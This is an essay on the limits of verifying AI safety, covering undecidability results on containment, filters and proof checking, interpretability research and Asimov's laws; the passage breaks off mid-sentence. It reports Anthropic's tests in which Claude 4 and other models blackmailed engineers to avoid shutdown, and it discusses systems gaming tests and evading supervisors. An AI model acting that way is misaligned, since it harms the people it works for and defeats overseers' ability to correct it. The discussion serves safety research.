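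There are shortcuts for simulating Antihydra, but they haven't settled whether it halts. The fifth step of the arithmetic rule replaces 1,209 steps of the machine. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg wrote code that makes long simulations of the rule much faster, using the fact that the last t binary digits of h determine the next t parities. The code splits h into a high part and a low part, multiplies the high part by 3ᵗ in one operation, and applies the rule only to the low part. The simulation still covers only finitely many steps.

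Conversely, some properties are easy to prove without a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, finding a parity a trillion steps ahead requires computing most of the steps in between. But the counter falls by at most 1 per step, so once it is above 2³⁷, Antihydra cannot halt within the next 137 billion steps of the rule, whatever the parities are.

If we fill in the one missing entry in Antihydra's table with any instruction, the new machine can never halt, because it has no missing entry left to reach. It does exactly what Antihydra does unless Antihydra reaches that entry, so its tape is just as hard to predict up to that point. Blanchard and colleagues leave machines with no missing entry out of their enumeration because they obviously run forever. The owners of the file-tidying assistant rely on the same kind of argument when they remove its permission to change the backup.

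## A program that would decide whether any other program does harm

The owners of the file-tidying assistant can protect the backup without reading the assistant's code. A more general safeguard would be an inspector that reads any program and its input before the run and reports whether the run would harm a human. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no such inspector can exist. It concludes that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible. The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends on further assumptions.

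### The reduction from halting

The argument uses three short programs. R is the program under inspection, and D is its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world.

```
Harm(R, D):      output TRUE if running R on D harms humans, otherwise FALSE
Control(R, D):   if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, block the run; otherwise allow it
HaltHarm(T, I):  run program T on input I; then carry out HarmHumans()
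```

HarmHumans() is a command that is certain to harm people and finishes in a finite time. T has no contact with the outside world, so running it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I, because otherwise it never reaches its second instruction, HarmHumans(). If Harm were always right, applying it to HaltHarm with the input (T, I) would show whether T stops on I, for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no program computes Harm. Control is impossible too, because whether it blocked the run would reveal the value of Harm.

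This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of harming humans, and the nature of harm plays no part in it.

The theorem concerns all programs, whereas a superintelligence would be one particular program, R. To apply the theorem to R, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any Turing machine, that D can contain any input to such a machine, and that R's language includes HarmHumans(). R can then stay fixed while D varies. If D contains the text of HaltHarm with some T and I, whether R harms anyone may depend on whether T stops. Even an inspector built only for R would therefore fail on some inputs.

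But the argument requires more than the ability to run any program. R must also carry out HarmHumans() whenever a program in its input contains that command. Such a machine is already dangerous, since D could consist of that command alone. An interpreter that runs any program but can only show the result on a screen does not meet this requirement. If nothing on the screen can cause harm, Harm is FALSE for every input, and the owners don't need an inspector.

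### From the theorem to the title

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Under this definition, a strategy that blocks even one harmless run fails to contain the machine. Without the quoted clause, a strategy could block every run it cannot prove harmless, and the theorem would not apply.

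Control also has to decide whether a program is harmful before it runs. In the paper's model, harm comes only from HarmHumans(), so a guard could let HaltHarm run and stop it when it reaches that command. The guard wouldn't have to predict whether T stops, because HaltHarm reaches the command only if T does. Real commands aren't labelled as harmful, and an ordinary email can start a chain of events that ends in an injury. This makes it hard to specify what the guard should block, but that difficulty doesn't come from the halting problem.

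The paper concludes that even in the best case we must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Any checker that always finishes with a yes or no must make some errors, but those errors can all be rejections of harmless programs, so that it never approves a harmful one.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification but argue that it works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and would need broad access to the world to help with epidemics or climate change. However, Myreen's proof about the compiler concerned x86 machine code, which is as general as any other language. A proof depends on how the particular program was written. Computability theory doesn't answer the important question of whether a program written with a proof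 in mind could also help with epidemics.

They also use the Busy Beaver to illustrate the difficulty. In 2021 nobody had yet determined whether about 40 of the five-state machines halt, so they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence with vastly more states would be harder to judge. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled all of those cases. Even a huge machine is easy to judge if it has no halting instruction, because it can never halt.

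Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, cites the theorem to support the claim that containment is "fundamentally unsolvable", and recommends risk management instead. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. Risk management may well be good advice, but the lack of a program that can check every other program for harm is no reason to prefer risk management to a proof about a particular system. Unpredictability would not rule out such a proof either.

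### When refusing approval does harm

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, had earlier constructed a dilemma in which one of two actions is clearly right and all the relevant information is available, yet no program can always find the right one. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must detain the engineer until it has established whether any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working. If no input would, the robot should release the engineer, and otherwise it should not.

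In one version the engineer also promises that the software always finishes within a time proportional to the length of its input. This rules out infinite loops, but the robot still can't always tell whether the software would ever divert a train. The software could run some other program for as many steps as its input has bits, and divert the train if that program has stopped by then. Some input then diverts a train if and only if the other program ever stops. If the robot tried every input in turn, it would eventually find one that diverts a train, if any exists, but it would hold an innocent engineer forever because the search would never end.

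A checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove harmless is therefore a good solution only if rejection does little harm. Rejection usually does little harm, because the owners can decline to install the software. Englert and colleagues also describe a military case in which drones inspect the software of self-driving convoys and must use deadly force if, and only if, it is malicious. Attacking every convoy whose software cannot be proved harmless would kill innocent passengers, while sparing all of them would let some attacks through.

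The proposed remedy is to make producers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. The robot then only has to check the proof, which takes a finite time. An honest engineer can write the software so that it has a short proof, for instance by adding a final routine that refuses any setting leading to a closed track. An engineer who fails to supply a proof loses the contract.

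Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They also foresee a government misusing their result to dismiss a war crime by an autonomous weapon as a provably unavoidable exception.

### Robots that always act in time

A robot's program normally keeps running, repeating a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and each cycle has to finish. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, pointed out that Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover such programs, and proved two similar results that do.

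The first result concerns a robot that obeys a rule while simulating 100 steps of some Turing machine in every cycle. If the simulated machine ever halts, the robot switches to actions that break the rule. The robot therefore obeys the rule forever if and only if the simulated machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts. The result assumes that the robot's memory can grow without limit, because the simulation may need more and more tape. It also assumes that programmers can combine robot programs in this way, and that some robot that obeys the rule would break it if given different actions.

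The second result covers robots with limited memory, and its assumptions are stronger:

- A robot can read the program, internal state and situation of any robot that it is about to influence.
- The verifier always answers yes or no, never "I don't know", and a robot can consult it within its own limits of time and memory.
- In some situation, one instruction always obeys the rule and another always breaks it, whichever robot sends it. Telling a robot at a junction to go left or right might be an example.

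A robot can then ask the verifier whether the instruction it is about to send to another robot of its own type will obey the rule. If the verifier answers yes, the robot sends the instruction that breaks the rule, and if it answers no, the robot sends the one that obeys. The robot makes the answer wrong in the same way that the lamp makes its forecast wrong, by doing the opposite. The proof does not use the halting problem, so it also covers verifiers that are not computer programs.

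The result depends on the robot having access to the verifier, so it does not rule out a verifier that needs a computer far larger than any the robot can use. The verifier could also defeat the trick by answering "I don't know", since it would then have said nothing false.

*Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) gives a cleaner version of the first result. Every cycle now takes at most a fixed number of instructions, and the robots can either run any computation or hand it to an outside computer. If standing idle obeys the rule, the proof uses a robot that stands idle while simulating a Turing machine and starts behaving like a disobedient robot if the machine halts. If standing idle breaks the rule, the proof uses a robot that behaves obediently during the simulation and goes idle if the machine halts. In both cases, the robot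 always obeys the rule if and only if the machine runs forever. The proof also needs a mild condition on the rule, which is that earlier behaviour never excuses a later violation of these kinds.

They also considered an examiner who tests a robot for a limited time and then gives a verdict. If the robot can see the verdict, it can obey the rule during the test and then make the verdict wrong, by breaking the rule if it passed or continuing to obey if it failed.

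Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components that keep a robot from acting unethically while it operates. I don't think they do, because a governor can inspect an instruction after the robot has chosen it, without having to predict the choice. In the situation that the 2021 proof relies on, one instruction always obeys the rule and the other always breaks it, so the governor can replace the second with the first. The theorems do support the paper's other recommendation, that designers should build systems to be correct from the start.

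### Systems built from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop their earlier proposal along these lines. They assume that someone has supplied a judge, a program that reads an AI's input and output and approves or rejects the output. They aim for an AI whose outputs the judge always approves.

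Their general method starts with a finite set of components that provably have some property, and a finite set of ways to combine them that provably preserve it. Anything built from these in finitely many steps also has the property, so the method yields infinitely many proven systems. It works well for finite running time. For example, a neural network layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, and so does any fixed stack of layers.

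The paper doesn't provide a similar set of components for avoiding harm, and a program built from harmless components may not be harmless. A tool that looks up passwords and a tool that posts text online may each be harmless alone, but together they can publish a password.

If a network always halts and takes inputs of exactly L bits, one can in principle decide whether it does harm by running it on all 2ᴸ inputs and applying the judge each time. But an input of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, which is too many to test.

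Melo and colleagues' easier solution is a filter. The judge checks each output during operation, and if it rejects one, the system instead gives a standard output that the judge is known to approve. The filtered system can never release an output that its judge rejects, and this is easy to prove even if nobody understands the network inside.

The filter also allows a checker to be cautious while excluding less safe behavior than one might expect. A checker that approves only filtered programs will reject many safe programs, but each of them has a filtered version that behaves the same way, only more slowly, because the filter never intervenes if the AI would never produce a rejected output. This approach works for any rule that the judge can apply to each action before the action takes effect. It does not work for a rule such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", because a customer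 can wait forever without any single action breaking the rule. The filter also requires a standard output that is safe in every situation, which the drone inspecting a convoy does not have.

The construction does not prove that the judge captures what people value. Melo and colleagues set that question aside and call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. They also point out that a guarantee covering only single outputs can fail to constrain an agent, which calls a language model repeatedly in a loop. The agent may never stop, and outputs that are each acceptable may together do something the judge would reject.

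The paper proposes forcing the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps, with either a counter or a penalty that grows with running time. An external counter guarantees a stop. The penalty guarantees one only if the trained system really pursues the score its designers chose, and whether it does is the problem the paper is meant to solve.

Despite the paper's title, halting does not resolve the undecidability by itself. As the railway software shows, the inputs also need a size limit. The paper states that a guarantee of halting only makes a system's alignment decidable and does not make the system aligned. It suggests limiting the number of possible states to around 2⁸⁰, which it calls tractable, but a checker covering a billion states per second would need about 38 million years to check them all.

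### All finite machines at once

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not remove the problem. Exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed finite system is safe, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee for a general AI must hold for every finite configuration, because self-modification might produce any of them. No algorithm can decide safety in that sense.

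The argument relies on a theorem that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any Turing machine, we can write a logical formula that describes a finite table in which each row is a moment in time and each column is a cell of the tape. The first row must show the starting tape, each later row must follow from the previous one by the machine's instructions, and some row must show the machine halting. If the machine halts, the record of its run is such a table; otherwise none exists. The statement "no finite table fits the formula" is therefore true exactly when the machine never halts, and no procedure can confirm every true statement of this kind.

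Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one finite system can be extremely slow. If the specification language is expressive enough, the worst cases are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe some of those problems have no fast solution. If they are right, no checker can be sound, complete and fast for all such specifications.

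These results would matter to a builder who needed one method for every rule and every configuration. But a builder with a particular rule can often prove it for all sizes at once. For example, a one-line proof shows that every queue of at least one person has a last person, however long the queue is. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that any given method will fail on some statements about all finite structures, but the builder's rule may not be among them.

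### Whether safety survives the next change

The second half of the reply concerns self-modification directly. Let Φ be a fixed procedure that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves its status, so that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. The theorem has three conditions:

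- If two programs behave identically, so do their successors.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under the first condition, whether a program "keeps its status" depends only on its behaviour. The silent program in the second condition keeps its status, and the program in the third does not, so Rice's theorem applies.

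Gumbau Mezquita then concludes, as a corollary, that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will remain safe after a modification. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In that example, a program is safe if it produces an output for every input, and the modification deletes every output except the one for input 0. The modified program is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every safe program. Whether the original program was safe is undecidable, but the corollary assumes that this is already known.

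The corollary does hold if we reverse the second condition, so that a silent program is safe and has a safe successor. This also fits most prohibitions better. Suppose the rule is "never delete the backup", and a nightly update turns every "archive" command into "delete". Consider a program that simulates some Turing machine and archives the backup if the machine halts. Today's version is safe because it contains no "delete" command. Tomorrow's version will delete the backup if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

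The owners don't need to decide it, because they can refuse that update for every program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes may take a system outside the theorem, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. If someone has proved that each permitted change keeps every safe program safe, the third condition fails. Then if the first version is safe, every later version is safe too, even if each one does something new.

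Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. On this view, an adequate supervisor must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, which needs its own supervisor, and so on without end, while a weaker supervisor would see only a limited sample of the first AI's behaviour. The claim about weaker supervisors is true of one that only runs tests. If the tested system can work out in advance which inputs the tests cover, it can behave well on those and badly on others, and it can do the same each time the tests are updated.

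But a supervisor can also check proofs. Coq, which checked the proof about five-state machines, is far less capable than the people who wrote that proof, and it does not modify itself.

The simplest set of permitted changes would let the assistant rewrite everything except a filter that blocks deletion of the backup. The assistant could still get much better at tidying files, but it could not make the filter faster or correct a mistake in the filter's rule. The owners would have to make those changes and prove the new filter correct.

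## Large language models and how far their makers understand them

A filter can protect the backup even if nobody understands the assistant's network. For anything the filter doesn't cover, the assistant's owners depend on what its makers can foresee. If the assistant runs on a large language model, the rules it follows came from training rather than from a programmer. Its makers wrote a program that adjusted billions of weights until the model was good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Further training then turned the model into an assistant.

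Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2023 that it understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why that mathematics produced the behaviour people saw. Anyone with the weights and enough time could calculate a reply by hand. The makers therefore have a complete description of the model but lack a way to know how it will behave in situations where they haven't run it.

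### Good forecasts of averages, poor forecasts of habits

Makers can forecast a model's average error well. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and a perfect one would have a loss of 0. As the amount of computation C spent on training grows, the loss closely follows a curve called a scaling law:

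L(C) = c + aC⁻ᵇ

Here the loss never goes below c, and a and b are positive constants. Makers train a series of small models, fit the three constants to the results, and use them to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes accurately predicting that model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation.

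*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) made a similar forecast for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time in one run correctly predicted the average success rate, on problems not used in training, up to 100,000 hours.

The average loss can hide a large change in a particular ability, though. Suppose one token in a million depends on some skill, and a larger model gives the right token a probability of 90% where a smaller one gave it 1%. That improvement lowers the average loss by only ln(90)/1,000,000, or about 0.0000045. Trends on particular tests can also reverse. The GPT-4 report mentions a test of whether a bet was wise given what the bettor knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse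 on it, but GPT-4 did better.

Models' habits are at least as hard to foresee. In fictional dilemmas that Anthropic set up, Claude 4 models and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no software tools. This training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over to models that act through tools.

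Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining an opportunity for misconduct very similar to the one in the test. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

### Predicting something smarter than oneself

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that no person could precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even knowing its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict all the decisions of a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system.

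In chess, the argument holds for unaided prediction. If you could predict a chess engine's move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and would be as strong as the engine. No human is that strong, so no human can do it unaided. But a beginner with a second copy of a deterministic engine, given the same settings and the same amount of calculation, can predict its every move without getting any better at chess. The argument therefore applies to what people can work out in their heads in the time available, not to what they can learn by running a copy.

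The proof also concerns every decision at once. If nobody can predict them all, at least one must go unpredicted, but the proof doesn't show how many do, or which. Even a weak chess player can often predict that an engine will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but offers this only as a simple heuristic. The paper acknowledges that a program less capable than a human overall can still surprise its makers by searching among options that humans handle badly.

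Yampolskiy's own examples include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers did not know what it would play on each turn, only that it would try to win. Its victory was less certain than people now tend to remember, since it had lost a match to Kasparov the year before. Today's best engines are a better example. Their ratings are roughly 800 points above those of the best humans, although the comparison is loose because the two rarely play each other. In the standard rating formula, a player who is *d* points stronger has this expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

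1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For *d* = 800 the result is 99%. The forecast uses only past results and doesn't require anyone to foresee the moves. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Observers can predict the outcome because they know the engine's goal and how good it is at achieving it.

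They can also know that the engine will follow the rules of chess. An engine chooses each move from a list of legal ones, so anyone who has proved that the list is always correct knows the engine will never move its king into check. So Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" does not follow from the argument.

The paper reports several objections to the claim that a superintelligent future would be wholly unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that people could predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences from economic reasoning, and more of it from their makers' values. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics would still rule out some possibilities. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some computationally irreducible processes can be predicted by ignoring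 small-scale details. All these forecasts are about broad results, which Yampolskiy's proof does not cover.

Predicting the outcome is less reassuring outside chess. Yampolskiy notes that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal and that most of them are unsafe. A chess engine can win with any sequence of winning moves without hurting anyone. An assistant told to free up disk space will probably succeed too, but it might do so by deleting the backup. The engine's goal is also explicit in its code, whereas the makers of a language model have to infer its goals from its behaviour. Claude 4's makers, for example, had not intended it to value its own survival above an engineer's privacy.

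### Chaitin's theorem

Another possible reason for pessimism is that a large network may be too complex for any theory to explain. A theorem that Gregory Chaitin proved in the early 1970s seems to support this. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use. Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has a number L such that it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, even though K(x) > L for all but finitely many strings.

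The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. It uses a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order, stops at the first one that concludes "K(x) > L" for some string x, and prints that x. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, plus the bits needed to write down L. If L is 20,000, which takes 15 bits to write, the program has about 10,015 bits. If the system could prove "K(x) > 20,000" for some string x, the program would print a string that the system had proved to have no program of 20,000 bits or less. But the system could also verify the program's run step by step, and so prove that the same string has a program of about 10,015 bits. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, even though fewer than one in 2⁹⁹⁹⁹ strings of 30,000 bits has a program of 20,000 bits or less.

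The formal system cannot prove one specific kind of statement, that a given string has no short description. Chaitin compared this to being unable to derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms, which is wrong if taken literally, because short axioms can prove very complex statements. Suppose someone picks the million digits of a number *n* by rolling dice. The statement "n + 0 = n" is about as complex as *n* itself, but it follows in one step from a very short axiom. The weights of a large language model may fill hundreds of gigabytes, but the system in the example could not prove that they need more than 2.5 kilobytes. So Chaitin's theorem cannot show that a model is too complex to explain. If anything, it means the makers cannot prove that no simple explanation exists.

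Having a short description of something is different from understanding it. The rule table for Antihydra, a Turing machine, fits on one line, but nobody knows whether the machine halts. A list of coin flips has no short description, yet there is nothing more to understand about it.

### What the neurons do

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings. Late in 2025, the front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects such research, still called it a surprising fact about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Much of the debate is about neurons. Each neuron computes one number from its inputs, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the signal that later layers read.

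Researchers long struggled to interpret neurons because many responded to apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activity into parts that were easier to interpret.

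In 2023 researchers rated how well they could explain the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model with open weights, estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that appeared to mix jobs turned out to have one original job that had been extended to related cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

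Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses are included. Other groups have found supporting evidence with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features sparse autoencoders produce.

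*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates a model's neurons and what they add to its output. One neuron adds the name "John" when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but its contribution is the same in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

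In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether plain-language descriptions of neurons can predict when the neurons fire. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a second model used them to judge whether each neuron would fire on a given passage. The judgments were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, which is an easier test than telling apart passages on similar subjects. They also found that most of the network's activity on any one token matters little, since setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs they measured to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

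That figure came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 could not be explained, roughly the share in Cammarata's audit of a different model, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would still affect every token. Even with a good description of every neuron, someone would have to work out what hundreds of thousands of them do together in an untested situation.

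testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether these results hold for models whose designs are secret, although at least some of the work probably transfers.

Partial understanding can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a test of the model's answers alone could miss.

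The largest research teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from full reverse-engineering by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, made partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning is a less complete guide to what it is doing.

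### Which lessons carry over

Lindsey also wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and habits, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its score on the test therefore poorly predicted its behaviour elsewhere.

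Some training does carry over to different situations. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model has no tools and does not face the dilemma itself, so these conversations look quite different from the test. Yet training on 3 million tokens of them reduced the misconduct rate on the test to about 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with carefully reasoned replies. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the misconduct rate was 19%.

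Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original failure occurred partly because the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, stories about well-behaved AIs should help even if they never mention blackmail. In one experiment, such stories together with documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A hypothesis that survives tests like these counts as real understanding, although the researchers arrived at it only after the behaviour had surprised them.

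Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Researchers at OpenAI studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrow misbehaviour. They found internal features corresponding to a "misaligned persona", and showed that a small amount of further training, even on unrelated data, could reverse the misalignment.

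Makers can also correct a failure without understanding it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the methods were judged by benchmark scores, so this approach works only if someone has already noticed the failure and found a way to measure it.

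### Reviewing code that AI has written

AI models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for developing their successors. People can read this code, unlike a model's weights, but they have to keep up with the volume.

Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubles, and the share that the firm later reverts does not rise. That would be good evidence against the fear that faster work brings a flood of changes so bad that the firm has to undo them. But if the share stayed the same, the firm would still revert twice as many changes, such as 40 out of 2,000 instead of 20 out of 1,000.

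The reversal rate is also weak evidence of whether anyone understood the code. If nothing visibly broke, the rate would be the same whether a developer studied every line or approved a change because the tests passed. It also leaves out security holes that nobody has found and faults that developers fixed with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

Code does not become harder to verify just because an AI wrote it. A reviewer can test it, trace what it does, or require a proof that a computer can check, as Englert and colleagues proposed for the railway software. Reviewers can use the same methods on agents that rewrite their own code, as long as the agents change the code and not the weights.

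A laboratory could understand every line of its training code and still be surprised by the model it produces. For example, Claude 4's blackmail came mainly from a lack of tool-use examples in its safety training, a gap that a reviewer looking for bugs in the code would not have found.

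## Asimov's First Law written as a rule for a planning program

The best-known rule against machines harming people is the First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's science-fiction story *Runaround* (1942). It forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm "through inaction". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others.

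Asimov drew his plots from the laws' failures. In *Runaround*, engineers on Mercury give the robot Speedy a weak order to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous area. Speedy has an unusually strong Third Law. It approaches the pool until the danger outweighs the order, retreats until the order outweighs the danger, and ends up circling at the distance where the two balance. According to a plot summary on the fan site Fandom, an engineer breaks the loop by exposing himself to lethal heat, which triggers the First Law.

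"Little Lost Robot" (1947) is about the inaction clause. Some people must work briefly in fairly harmless gamma radiation, and robots keep rescuing them from it. Officials therefore obtain robots whose First Law forbids injuring people but doesn't mention inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing it can catch the weight in time, and then let it fall, because no law obliges the robot to catch it.

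### What a programmer would have to settle

*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats Asimov's stories as thought experiments about robot design. The stories leave many decisions to the programmer, including who counts as human. A builder could define humans by skin colour or accent. In one story, a robot concludes that its companion robot is human and fitter than other humans to give orders.

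The word "harm" is just as unclear. A mind-reading robot in another story counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. A robot can also do harm without knowing it. In one plot, a robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot serves it, poisoning someone. A character complains that the First Law should have included the words "to its knowledge".

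Orders can conflict, and the laws give an owner no more authority than anyone else. If the file-tidying assistant followed the laws, a stranger's email could cancel its owners' instructions.

The inaction clause requires a robot to weigh risks. Asimov's first robot, Robbie, snatches a child out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. That choice is easy, but the laws include no rule for comparing a probable bruise to one person with a small chance of another's death. They also include no limit on how long a robot may spend gathering information while someone is in danger.

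Clarke also added a law that a robot may help make another robot only if the new one is subject to the laws too. A self-modifying system would have to apply this law to every successor.

Asimov's stories are good evidence of what happens when a rule contains words like "human" and "harm" that nobody has defined. Clarke concluded from them that "it is not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules. That is too broad, since a chess engine can reliably follow the rules of chess, which define every term they use.

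### Two rules for a software robot

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn part of the law into something a program could check. Their main example is a software robot, or "softbot", that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

Weld and Etzioni's softbot uses a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to a goal. The planner has a list of possible actions and the effects of each. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the planner has a complete and correct description of the initial state, that only the softbot's actions change the world, and that every action has exactly its listed effects.

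They proposed two kinds of rule. Let C(f) be a condition on a file f, such as "f is on tape or f is still on the disk". Let W₀ be the initial state and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of the plan's n actions. The two rules then mean:

```
dont-disturb(C):  for every f, if C(f) is true in W₀,
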